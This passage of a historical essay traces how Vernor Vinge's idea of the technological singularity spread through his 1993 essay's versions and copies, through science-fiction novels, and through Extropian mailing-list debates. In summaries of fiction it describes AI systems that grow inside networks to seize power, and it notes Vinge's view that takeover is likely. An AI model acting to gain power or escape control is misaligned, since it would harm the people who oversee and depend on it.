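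Its readers are harder to describe. APC's *Whole Earth*, an entry in a directory of the alternative press, describes them as people interested in alternative culture. In a mailing-list post, the novelist Charlie Stross (2002) called the magazine the "flagship magazine of the intelligent greens", though he expected to write for it himself. The contents list of the Winter issue in Whole Earth Review (1993) fits both descriptions. The main subject was the sexual abuse of children, and other articles dealt with small farms, schools and the corporation. Vinge's essay began on page 88 in the technology section, followed by reviews of his novels and then "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" by the neuroscientist William H. Calvin. The editors accompanied the idea with an article that had a warning in its title, which *Omni* had not done.

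### What changed between the versions

Vinge described the magazine text as "slightly changed". The argument survives, but the changes are larger than that suggests. An in-between version, *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), keeps nearly all the material of the symposium paper but has much of the magazine's new wording. Vinge may well have revised the whole paper before it was cut for the magazine, though it is unclear who made the cuts.

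| | Symposium paper (Vinge's own copy) | Revised long text | Magazine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sources | 30, some annotated | 32, some annotated | 12 numbered notes and 18 "other sources" |
| Remark about ideas spreading in eighteen months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asimov's fantasy of a willing slave | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying allowed | Any complete copy or translation | Complete noncommercial copies | Complete noncommercial copies |

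The biggest omission from the Whole Earth Review version is the abstract, which contains the paper's most dramatic statement, that "the human era will be ended" shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. The magazine also left out the subtitle about surviving the post-human era.

The magazine version also leaves out the symposium paper's references to Greg Bear's "Blood Music", where the great change takes hours, and to a law against thinking machines from Frank Herbert's *Dune*. It omits Good's moral rule about treating one's inferiors well and the remark that the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else.

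Small edits made Vinge sound more certain. "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge" of a great change became "We are on the edge", and the word "largely" was cut from his statement that his forecast was based largely on the hardware trend. Magazines normally make such cuts, but these removed signs that he was making an argument.

Oddly, the magazine's editing made Vinge's use of fiction harder to see, even though Brand praised it in his introduction. Nine of the 30 sources in the symposium paper are works of fiction, and Vinge cited them by number in the text, alongside the physicists and computer scientists. In the magazine, all twelve numbered notes are to nonfiction. The stories, now ten with the addition of Asimov's "Runaround", are listed among the "other sources" at the end, with no indication of which point each one supports.

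Later references sometimes mix the versions of Vinge's essay. One bibliographic record combines the title and wording of the symposium version with the page numbers of the magazine version, which is shorter and has a different title.

### Two copying notices

Someone had to find and scan an old page to copy the *Omni* column, but not the 1993 essay. In a notice at the top of his own copy, Vinge allowed anyone to copy, translate and distribute the entire article "in any medium", as long as the notice stayed on it. He did not rule out selling copies. The notice on the magazine text also requires the article to be complete, but it permits only noncommercial reproduction and does not mention translation.

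Both notices require a complete copy, so anyone who posted Vinge's essay under his terms had to include the objections, the doubts about safety and the ways the singularity might not happen.

An early online copy of *Technological Singularity* shows how confusing the copying terms could be. It comes from the Electronic Newsstand, which offered magazine articles through Gopher, a system of menus for fetching files that was popular just before the web. The file has Vinge's permission at the top and the Newsstand's standard notice strictly forbidding unauthorised copying at the bottom.

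People copied it anyway. Moravec's directory at Carnegie Mellon University still has *Technological Singularity* in the magazine version, without Brand's introduction. This copy and the Newsstand's share stray spaces in the middle of words, such as "predic ted" and "nat ure", so both almost certainly come from one electronic file. Moravec had known the argument since at least 1982, so his copy doesn't suggest that the essay converted him, but it made the essay available to visitors to a leading roboticist's pages.

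The essay also appears on a Thai university's computer engineering site and on a website about MRI scanning. The MRI site's copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), is a printout from January 2022. Vinge also listed translations into Belorussian and Punjabi that other people had told him about. These translations are weak evidence of a worldwide readership, because one was on a site about web hosting and the other on a site for discount codes. The sites' owners may have cared more about getting a link from a university page than about reaching people who read those languages.

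Most of these copies are undated or date from long after 2000. They show that the notices worked and that people still thought the essay worth keeping, but not how many people read it in the 1990s.

### NASA's name on the essay

In his credit line, Vinge accurately wrote that the article was for a symposium sponsored by the NASA Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and that readers could retrieve it from NASA's technical reports server. He did not say that NASA agreed with him or had checked his reasoning.

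Vinge's paper does not seem to have been peer reviewed. The foreword explains why the committee invited its speakers and mentions no referees. The paper itself records only informal scrutiny. Vinge thanked John Carroll, a colleague at San Diego State, and Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems for discussing a draft, and credited an unnamed reviewer with the point about a sinister elite. That is ordinary for an invited talk, especially at a meeting for people interested in "speculative far-term concepts", but a journal would normally require much more scrutiny of a forecast about the end of the human era.

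Later labels often make Vinge's essay sound more official. A 2019 blog copy has "Research Paper 1993" in its heading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's site, which reprints the essay as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993), calls it "an academic paper". A citation record lists NASA as the organisation behind it, and the AI news site The Decoder opens its copy with the line about NASA. None of this is exactly false, but a reader who saw only the label could easily suppose that NASA experts had reviewed the argument.

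Nobody seems to have asked readers at the time whether they believed Vinge because of NASA, but the people who copied the essay evidently thought the connection worth keeping. Readers of the printed proceedings would have found other reasons for caution, such as one contributor's proposal for an organisation to survey, explore and eventually colonise the Milky Way. Those who found the essay on a website saw NASA's name but none of the other papers.

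## The novels and stories that carried the idea

By 1993 Vinge had been writing fiction about superhuman minds for three decades. He could assert in an essay that such minds were coming and that nobody could describe them, but in a novel he also needed characters readers could follow. He told Blaschke that this difficulty had affected his writing almost from the start.

Vinge and the writers who took up the subject all found ways to keep human beings in the story, and each of these choices affected what readers learned about the singularity. In most of these works, the superhuman minds are short-lived, far away or already gone.

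### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's letter

Vinge wrote his first story on the subject in 1962, during his last year of high school. In an introduction in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalled wanting to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. His younger sister said the plot sounded dull, except for the part about the chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and save the important one until he was famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story.

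The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret maze of tunnels under Michigan, where scientists have connected his brain to an optical computer. Someone has forgotten to disconnect the computer from the government's central files, and Norman copies everything in them. Afraid of being executed for knowing military secrets, he runs for Canada in orange Bermuda shorts, using tactics from adventure novels. Before soldiers catch him, he deduces that the army has missed a Soviet spy ring.

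Because the hero is an animal, the computer makes him only about as intelligent as a bright child, so Vinge could describe his mind from the inside. Other writers had used similar heroes. SF Encyclopedia mentions the cat and rodents in James White's "The Conspirators" (1954) and the intellectually disabled man in Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959).

The superhuman mind comes up only at the end. General Pederson wants to stop the project before anyone tries it on a man, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". Then he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders plans to be next. Pederson decides that no invention can really be suppressed and that he must go ahead. Vinge made the same argument about competition in 1993. Pederson also reflects that this invention increases the capacity for invention, which is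 the core of Good's intelligence explosion. The story appeared a year after Good's paper, but Vinge said in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* he probably did not find the paper until the 1990s. He thought he had picked up ideas that Good and others had "put into the air".

Vinge never wrote the sequel about the man. He once tried "something similar", and Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's recollection is the only known source for the letter, and later versions differ from it. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a page on a personal website, has Campbell reply to a proposal with "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) connects the rejection with a proposed sequel to "Bookworm, Run!",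 but by Vinge's account Campbell rejected a different story.

Classics of Science Fiction calls Campbell's verdict silly, since he had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs before either existed. But a writer can describe a rocket without knowing how to build one, whereas a brilliant character's decisions have to come from the writer. LessWrong's *Vinge's Law* gives Yudkowsky's wording of the rule, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The novelist Larry Niven noticed that a writer can partly get round this by spending months on a puzzle and letting the character solve it in seconds. This produces a character who thinks faster than the author, the kind of mind Vinge called weakly superhuman, but it does not help with thoughts the author could never have had at any speed. Campbell was probably right that a writer cannot portray a superhuman mind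 from the inside, but a writer can still show how it affects other people.

Vinge himself decided to keep superhuman characters offstage or to show them while they were children, in disguise or senile. He explained this in a note to the story in his 1987 paperback collection, *True Names ... and Other Dangers*. The note also defines the singularity, partly in words from the *Omni* column. Mark Twain could have predicted television, Vinge wrote, but a dog never could. Writers could only creep up on the singularity and "hang ten at its edge", like surfers with their toes over the front of the board. The paperback cost $2.95 and gave readers a definition by the term's inventor six years before the essay.

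### True Names

Vinge got the idea for *True Names* from an online conversation with a stranger. He told Kevin Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview, that his university got a small computer with dial-in lines in 1978 or 1979, and that he bought a terminal and a slow modem to work from home. One day someone started typing to him through a program called Talk. Each tried to find out who the other was, until Vinge said he had to go because he was really a "personality simulator". He then realised he had just lived through a science-fiction story.

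In the story, illegal users of a worldwide network meet in an imaginary landscape of swamps and castles, where they appear as witches and warlocks. They hide their legal names, because anyone who learns a warlock's "true name" has power over him. Federal agents identify one of them, Mr. Slippery, and force him to hunt the Mailman, a newcomer who may be trying to take over the world. To defeat the Mailman, he and another user, Erythrina, merge their minds with computing systems around the world. They discover that the Mailman is an artificial intelligence from a military project, designed to run inside larger systems and slowly become more powerful.

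In "True Names", Vinge describes a superhuman mind by briefly giving one to an ordinary man. At the height of the battle, Mr. Slippery's old self is "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The image conveys the size of the difference without depicting any superhuman thoughts. Afterwards he and Erythrina give up their powers, though she has started a copy of herself that can live on in the network.

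The story suggests that networks might produce superhuman minds in two ways, through a program that grows or through people who join themselves to machines. Both are among the four routes in Vinge's 1993 essay. But the historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks*, found that computer scientists mostly took other things from the story. The designers of Habitat, an online game of 1985, borrowed its idea of a shared imaginary place and put Vinge's face on the game's money. The story's anonymous users inspired Tim May, a former Intel physicist who read it in 1986, to campaign for encryption. Richard Stallman, a founder of the free software movement, used to say that the story "expresses the spirit of hacking best", according to the hackers' bibliography that lists *True Names ... and Other Dangers*. None of these interests depends on superhuman minds. But Abbate was studying cyberspace, so she had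 less reason to collect reactions to that part of the story.

Minsky did react to that part. He made the story the subject of a speech at a science-fiction awards banquet, then wrote an afterword for a new edition, warning that the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs that made themselves more and more powerful. Abbate dates the afterword to 1983, but the copyright page of *True Names* (Vinge, 1981) gives November 1984 for the first printing of that edition. The story now had an advantage over the *Omni* column, because a warning from a leading AI researcher appeared in the same book.

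### Marooned in Realtime

Vinge's novel *The Peace War* (1984) introduced the "bobble", a force field inside which time stops. In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime*, people have used bobbles to travel into the future, some of them against their will. They come out to find that everyone else disappeared in the twenty-third century. The few hundred people left gather about fifty million years later to try to start again. Somebody murders one of their leaders, Marta Korolev, by leaving her outside when the others' bobbles close. She lives out her life alone while no time passes for the others. Wil Brierson, a detective from around 2100, has to find the killer.

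The survivors also argue about where everyone went. Some think aliens wiped out humanity, and others think people destroyed themselves. The last traveller to leave remembers people working in close contact with computers and making faster progress every year, and he suspects they became something greater. Vinge favoured this answer but never confirmed it. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel's singularity "implied".

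Because of the jump in time, Vinge never had to describe the event. His characters know what came before it and what the planet looks like long afterwards, and they have to guess the rest. A dramatic transformation scene would have been a worse fit for the claim that nobody can see past the singularity. The story also makes it clearer than the essay does that a singularity could look much like an extinction to anyone left behind.

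The detective plot encourages readers to compare theories, which is fairer than announcing the right one. But Vinge chose the rival theories and invented all the evidence, so a reader who found the singularity the most convincing explanation had compared it only with the alternatives in the book.

*Marooned in Realtime* seems to have influenced some writers more than the 1983 column did. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion with readers, one participant suggested that the singularity's "official kickoff" was "Souls in Silicon", by Frederik Pohl and Moravec, in the November 1993 issue of *Omni*. Stross replied that Vinge had published first, in March 1993, and had described the idea informally in *Marooned in Realtime*. He did not mention the column. The novel was also why Brand had approached Vinge.

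### A Fire Upon the Deep

For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented a galaxy in which the laws of physics limit intelligence more in some regions than in others. Near the centre, almost no thought is possible. Earth lies farther out in the Slow Zone, where human minds work normally but machines cannot surpass them and nothing travels faster than light. Farther out still, ships can travel faster than light and computers are more intelligent. Godlike minds called Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend.

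Human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive and wake the Blight, a hostile Power that begins to take over civilisations. One ship escapes, carrying children and possibly a means of stopping the Blight. It lands on the world of the Tines, doglike animals that think in packs. A single Tine is barely intelligent, but four or more together make one person, whose character changes when a member dies or a new one joins. Vinge could describe this group mind from the inside because it is only about as intelligent as a human.

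He told Blaschke that the Zones were a "gimmick" and "a very tunable restriction on progress". The Zones separate humans from superhumans in space rather than in time, so both can exist at once and the plot can move between them. He also likened the singularity, a mystery about the near future, to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations.

The characters follow the crisis through a network of public messages that closely resembles the Usenet of 1992. Posts arrive late, after passing through several translations, from senders nobody can check. Some posters think the Blight is harmless, while others blame the human race for it and call for its extermination. One contributor's messages read like nonsense but turn out to contain part of the truth. The novel plausibly suggests that people faced with a mind they could not understand might argue about it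 confidently with very little information.

If the Zones were real, a singularity on Earth would be impossible. Vinge did not believe in them, and he admitted that realistic space adventure now required "almost fantastical assumptions". But a reader who did not know the essay could enjoy the whole novel without suspecting that Vinge expected superhuman minds on Earth by 2030.

The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), could mislead such a reader further. Its characters live thousands of years from now in the Slow Zone, where artificial intelligence has never fulfilled its promise, and they do not know why. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* notes the irony that the reader knows what they will never discover. At the end they plan their next voyage in the wrong direction.

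### Greg Bear and Marc Stiegler

Greg Bear's "Blood Music" appeared in the June 1983 issue of *Analog*, five months after Vinge's column. Magazines buy stories well in advance, so Bear was probably not responding to it. In the story, a biologist named Vergil Ulam makes some of his own blood cells intelligent and injects himself with them to smuggle them out of the laboratory. The cells learn quickly and start to rebuild him, then spread to other people. The narrator is a friend who watches with growing alarm until he is infected too. Bear expanded the story into a novel in 1985, using people who are immune to the cells as witnesses.

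Vinge cited "Blood Music" in 1993, although it doesn't quite match any of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, because its new minds are neither computers nor improved humans. A reader would remember the idea that one careless employee might create such intelligence by accident.

Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", from the April 1989 *Analog*, has almost the opposite mood. An ordinary woman who distrusts new technology accepts a pill that repairs her back and later, after more hesitation, a computer for her head. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, notes that each invention worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". By the end she has moved beyond the human condition. According to WordDisk's *Marc Stiegler*, her firm sense of self helps steady humanity when it meets an alien mind.

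Stiegler got round Campbell's objection by changing his heroine in small steps, each easy to understand from the one before. Her personality gives the story continuity. By the end she may be a greater mind, or only a contented person with very good equipment. Even so, Stiegler gave readers a reason to think they might like the result, which the essay hardly did.

The story names the singularity as Vinge's idea, although a passage in the historical dictionary of science fiction credits "Vernor and Vinge", apparently a misprint. Stiegler defines it differently from Vinge, as the point when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". This definition describes accelerating change but doesn't mention superhuman minds. The story also puts the event much later than Vinge did. A reader in JumpCrisscross's discussion thread, *The Gentle Seduction (1989)*,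 quoted the line that it would take "at least a hundred years". Someone who learned the word from this story would have connected it with Vinge but not with superhuman minds, which he considered essential.

### Ken MacLeod and "the Rapture for nerds"

The Scottish writer Ken MacLeod used the singularity in a series of political novels. In *The Stone Canal* (1996), a speaker promises that people will one day control it as they learned to control fire. Vinge, who invented the concept, thought no one could. By the mid-1990s, then, a novelist could take the concept for granted and disagree with Vinge about the politics.

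MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) is about people whom the singularity left behind. Its heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, belongs to the Division, a military force that guards humanity against the Outwarders, posthuman minds living near Jupiter. Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Cassini Division* explains that these minds once copied people by force and enslaved the copies to build a wormhole. They then fell into a long decline, but may be waking up. The Division plans to attack first, although it cannot understand what they want, as Glenn (2020) points out in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*. MacLeod solved the problem of describing the Outwarders by telling the story from their enemies' side. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, loved the book but could not decide whether its heroine was humanity's saviour or its biggest mass murderer.

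The novel also made a joke famous, though the joke's origin is unknown. A character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Jef Poskanzer, a reader in the 2012 discussion, remembered it as Ellen's mockery of the Outwarders. Shalizi's review also uses "for", but "the rapture of the nerds" later became the usual form. In an interview that Canavan (2008) quotes, Stross used "of" and credited MacLeod with the phrase. Four years later Stross wrote that MacLeod had said he got it from somewhere else, but Stross could not remember where.

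He was not the first to make fun of believers either. The historical dictionary quotes an anonymous piece in the Spring 1994 issue of *Science Fiction Eye* that treats belief in the singularity as an illness whose sufferers think microelectronics is boring and genetic engineering is already obsolete.

In MacLeod's novel, the superhuman minds are real, and a military force exists because of them. The joke is about people who hoped to become such minds. Outside the novel, people have used it to dismiss the whole forecast. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) calls the phrase a "derisive term" for the singularity. The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) complains that "singularity" was a useful term with a clear meaning until it became the "Rapture of the Nerds", and asks for a replacement. That is one blogger's opinion, but it shows that a line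 of dialogue could remain attached to the idea long after many people had forgotten who spoke it.

### Where the stories appeared

No sales figures for these works have turned up, but the places where they appeared and the prizes they won give some idea of their readers.

| Work | First publication | Main awards and nominations |
|---|---|---|
| "Bookworm, Run!" | *Analog*, March 1966 | None found |
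| *True Names* | Dell paperback, 1981 | Hugo and Nebula nominations |
| "Blood Music" | *Analog*, June 1983 | Hugo and Nebula awards |
| *Marooned in Realtime* | *Analog* serial and book, 1986 | Prometheus Award; Hugo nomination |
| "The Gentle Seduction" | *Analog*, April 1989 | Nominations in the *Locus* and *Analog* polls |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Book, 1992 | Hugo Award, shared with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*; Nebula nomination |
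| *The Stone Canal* | Book, 1996 | Prometheus Award |
| *The Cassini Division* | Book, 1998 | Nebula nomination |
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | Book, 1999 | Hugo, Prometheus and John W. Campbell Memorial awards |

Four of the nine works appeared in *Analog*, so a long-term subscriber could have read about superhuman minds there repeatedly over 23 years, whereas *Omni* readers got a single page in one issue. The Hugo also suggests an audience of committed science fiction readers, since members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention vote for it. *Marooned in Realtime* won the Prometheus Award, which goes to libertarian fiction, so it had admirers who shared the Extropians' politics a year before the first issue of *Extropy*.

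Reprints also suggest demand, since publishers usually reprint stories they expect to sell. Author Wars' *True Names* lists the story in five books, including an anthology compiled for a scholarly association. Author Wars' *The Gentle Seduction* lists Stiegler's story in a collection named after it and in an anthology about nanotechnology. But "True Names" was out of print by January 1995, just as the web was making the essay easy to find.

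### Fiction as an argument

Vinge said in the *Reason* interview that science fiction might do for humanity what dreaming does for a sleeper. Dreams are "mostly nonsense", he said, but people occasionally wake up and realise they have underestimated a danger or a possibility. A story can do this because it follows the consequences for particular people. In "Bookworm, Run!", for example, a general who hates the invention decides to build it, which illustrates the claim in Vinge's essay that competition would defeat any ban.

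Writing a story can also expose contradictions, especially in hard science fiction, whose writers try to stay consistent with known science. Some of the numbers in "Bookworm, Run!" are consistent with each other. The government's files hold about 10¹⁵ bits, and Norman's computer eventually copies 10¹⁴ bits a day. At that rate, copying all the files takes about ten days, well within the six weeks available in the plot.

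The limit on Norman's range is also implausible. He loses his mind if he goes more than about fifteen miles from his computer, supposedly because the signals take too long. Light covers fifteen miles and back in less than a fifth of a millisecond, and a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so the delay should hardly affect a brain. The limit exists so that the soldiers can catch him. Like the Zones and the bobbles, it keeps the story at a human scale, and it has no basis in any forecast.

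Consistency would not make a story true. In a 2008 passage quoted by The Daily Omnivore, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and gave domed cities and commuting by jet pack as examples. "Bookworm, Run!" provides another example, a 1984 in which fusion generators sell for $25. Vinge's predictions in *True Names* were much more accurate, and he told Kelly that some participants in online games were already robots. But a good guess about networks in 1981 is little evidence that a network can become a superhuman mind.

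Writers choose their scenarios because they make good stories, and several have said so. In an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Cory Doctorow wrote that such stories relate to futurism as romance novels relate to love. Stross complained in the 2008 interview that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and used it as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything. Vinge created villains such as the Mailman and the Blight for the sake of drama, but for the same reason he had to invent explanations for why superhuman minds had not taken over everything, although he thought a takeover was the most likely outcome.

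Vinge treated the experience of science-fiction writers as a kind of evidence. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that hard science fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall" across the future. He expected other creative people to run into it too, and had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to amaze readers once technology could do everything. He told Blaschke that people who thought about technical progress mostly came to the idea independently. If true, their agreement would be some evidence for it. But he told *Reason* that he had grown up immersed in stories by Olaf Stapledon, Poul Anderson and Campbell that pointed the same way. Writers who read the same magazines can easily reach the same conclusion even if it is wrong.

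## What the archives of mailing lists and web pages show

Most people who read Vinge's novels left no record of what they thought. Some of his readers argued on the Extropians' mailing list, which opened in 1991, about whether the singularity would happen, what the word meant and how to tell other people about it. Many of their messages survive, with names, dates and times.

### The Extropians' list

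The Extropians' mailing list was tiny by a magazine's standards. In March 1995 the British newspaper *The Observer*, in one of several press portraits of the movement, reported that the Extropians had about 360 paid members and that another 500 people read the list. That total of 860 is roughly one person for every thousand copies in *Omni*'s audited monthly circulation of 1980.

Some subscribers later became well known. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler, Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson among the prominent members. It also names Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whom Tabarrok considers the likely candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. A selection made in 2023 favours people who became famous, so it is little guide to the typical subscriber. Tabarrok read through the archive and was surprised at how much of the modern argument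 about AI these people had already discussed in 1996.

The public archive starts in that year, so it does not show how subscribers reacted when Vinge's essay appeared in 1993. No one knows what the silent readers among *The Observer*'s 500 thought of the singularity, or how many of them skipped the subject. Usenet has larger gaps because the computers that carried it deleted old posts to make room for new ones. Most of the posts that remain are ones somebody happened to save.

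### What newcomers read

Extropians wrote a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) for newcomers. A partial copy survives as *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues. It recommends ten books on the basics of Extropian thought, including Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children* and Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Two are fiction, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, and none is by Vinge. Since Stiegler used "singularity" for change too fast to keep up with, a newcomer who read the books could easily have learned the word in a sense that did not require superhuman minds.

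The FAQ's own answer would not have corrected this, because neither of its two definitions requires anyone to create a mind greater than human. Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey described a feedback loop in which new technology supports a larger population, and more brains then produce the next technology sooner. They expected growth to slow as it approached physical limits such as the speed of light. Progress must therefore be fastest at some point, which they called the singularity because it happens only once. They then gave Vinge's "different definition", a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and expected the horizon to recede as people approached it. They took this definition from *Marooned in Realtime*, where humanity seemed to have "ascended".

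Computers do come into the FAQ's forecast, which gives 2035 as the most common guess. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second.
2. A personal computer of 1998 handles about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, and 100 of them cost as much as hiring one engineer. An engineer's price therefore buys about 2 × 10¹² bits a second.
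3. The brain is ahead by a factor of 50,000. If computers double in power for their price every two years, they close the gap in about 32 years.

That gives 2030, not 2035, and it treats raw bit rate as a measure of thought. The text is also hard to date. Robert Munafo, who keeps the copy on a personal website, kept revising it until 2011, and a remark about clock speeds levelling off at 5 gigahertz cannot come from the 1990s. The page is good evidence of what members generally taught newcomers, but not of the exact words anyone read in 1996.

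### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky was 17 when he put the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in 1996. A later version, numbered 1.2.5 (Yudkowsky, 2001), opens with the question of what happens to the doubling of computer speed once computers do the research. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out a similar argument in 1985, but Yudkowsky made it short enough to fit in an email.

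On 16 November 1996, Yudkowsky put it to the list in a few lines. Computer power doubles every two years. It really doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as experienced by whoever is doing the research. So once computers match human researchers, they take two years to double their own speed. They now think twice as fast and get through the next two years' work in one. After that they need six months, then three, and the total is

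2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and only a day or two of the four years remains. Infinitely many more doublings fit into that time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like the growth equation with φ = 2.

The sum is correct. The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, no matter how many have gone before. Hanson had already objected that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Suppose that each doubling needs some fixed multiple of the work that the last one needed:

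| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Years taken by successive doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | No limit; steady doubling |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | No limit; progress slows |

The argument therefore still holds if the work gets somewhat harder, but fails if the work doubles each time or if any part of a doubling takes a fixed time. If building and testing a new chip takes three months however fast its designers think, doublings can't happen more than four times a year. Progress would still be astonishing, but it would not become infinite by any date.

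Yudkowsky told Hanson that difficulty did not matter, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step to subjective years needed a more detailed argument. Another subscriber replied that the machines start out as intelligent as people, so more speed is all they need. That is a fair answer to Hanson's point about smartness, but it does not support the step to subjective years. Eugene Leitl rejected even the opening premise, saying that computers had entered a "saturation zone" and that memory access was hardly getting faster.

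The best evidence against the assumption came from the trend. Finney pointed out on 30 November that engineers were already using fast computers to design faster ones. If better tools kept arriving and each doubling still took two years, the work must have been getting harder at about the rate the tools improved. That looks more like the third row of the table than the first. The evidence is not conclusive, because people were still doing much of the thinking and their brains had not become faster.

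Yudkowsky did not believe the arithmetic either. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996) is a letter, copied to the list, to someone whom *Fortune* had interviewed on that subject. It includes a six-line "Quick Intro To The Singularity" that used a doubling time of eighteen months, which put infinity three years after human equivalence instead of four, and gave the date as about 2025. The date is consistent with the assumptions, since going from 10¹² operations a second to the brain's supposed 10¹⁷ takes nearly 17 doublings, or 25 years, and three more years lead to 2025. Yudkowsky told the recipient that human history would end in less than thirty years, but a few lines later he called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic because growth runs into limits, and too pessimistic because they left out any gain in intelligence. The archive has no reply from the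 recipient, who could have answered privately or not at all.

When Hanson criticized the argument again in September 1998, Yudkowsky replied that it was an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He still expected something at least as drastic, for other reasons. The simplest version of the argument, and the easiest to pass on, was therefore one that its author defended only as an introduction. The web page's date for human-equivalent computers also changed, from about 2035 in the version Hanson quoted to 2021 in a later one.

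### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Subscribers had also been arguing for some time about what "singularity" meant. In September 1997 one suggested keeping the word for extremely rapid change and calling the limit to prediction "the horizon", so that people would be less likely to use "singularity" as an excuse to stop thinking. In July 1998 a subscriber distinguished failing to predict what would happen from being unable to imagine the possibilities at all, which was what worried Vinge.

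In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) tried to get people to examine Vinge's version of the idea carefully. He invited 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's writings. According to *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, each could write up to 1,500 words. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied to them, and anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and Dyson were among the 21 who did not comment. The thirteen were mostly list regulars and science-fiction writers, so their opinions are a poor guide to what scientists in general thought.

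Bostrom, then a philosophy student in London, separated three claims that people were calling "the singularity". "Verticality" is the claim that progress will become extremely fast, "Superintelligence" that someone will create a mind greater than human, and "Unpredictability" that nobody can know what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three. People could still disagree about whether very fast progress and superhuman minds would count as a singularity if the results were predictable. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

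Bostrom thought unpredictability the weakest of the three and a "mental block". If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, no present action would have foreseeable consequences, so nobody would have a reason to try to bring about a good one. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the future would depend on its values, which its makers could influence. It might want only to turn the universe into park benches, though he could not see why anyone would build one that did. All this assumes that the makers give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could prevent them from doing so.

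Finney attacked the same claim by taking up a common comparison. People often said that posthumans, the greater minds that might succeed us, would be as far beyond our understanding as humans are beyond that of insects. Finney replied that insects predict people fairly well, within the limits of what an insect needs to know. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years without understanding them. People might likewise predict simple things about posthumans while missing almost everything in their thoughts. This is a good answer to the claim that *nothing* would be predictable, but it offers little comfort, since a butterfly's instincts don't help it when someone ploughs up the meadow.

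Hanson argued that the comparison with animals was misleading. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot handle abstract ideas at all, whereas people have language and sciences of mind, and can work in groups on problems too big for one person. He expected the future to get gradually harder to foresee, as usual, but saw no "opaque wall" ahead. He wrote that Vinge's word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke some of his fans for criticizing those who tried.

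Anders Sandberg, who would list nine meanings of the word in 2009, had already distinguished three, and the novelist Damien Broderick described them in the discussion:

- The Transcension: people change, by augmentation or by uploading their minds to computers, into something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point: progress stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon: the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is happening.

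The Inflexion Point is essentially the definition that Eder and McCluskey gave newcomers in the FAQ. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because it was so overwhelming. Discussions of it tended to end with someone saying that nobody could predict anything, much as religious believers might end a discussion with "It is the Will of God". It also made people feel helpless, as though the outcome were destined.

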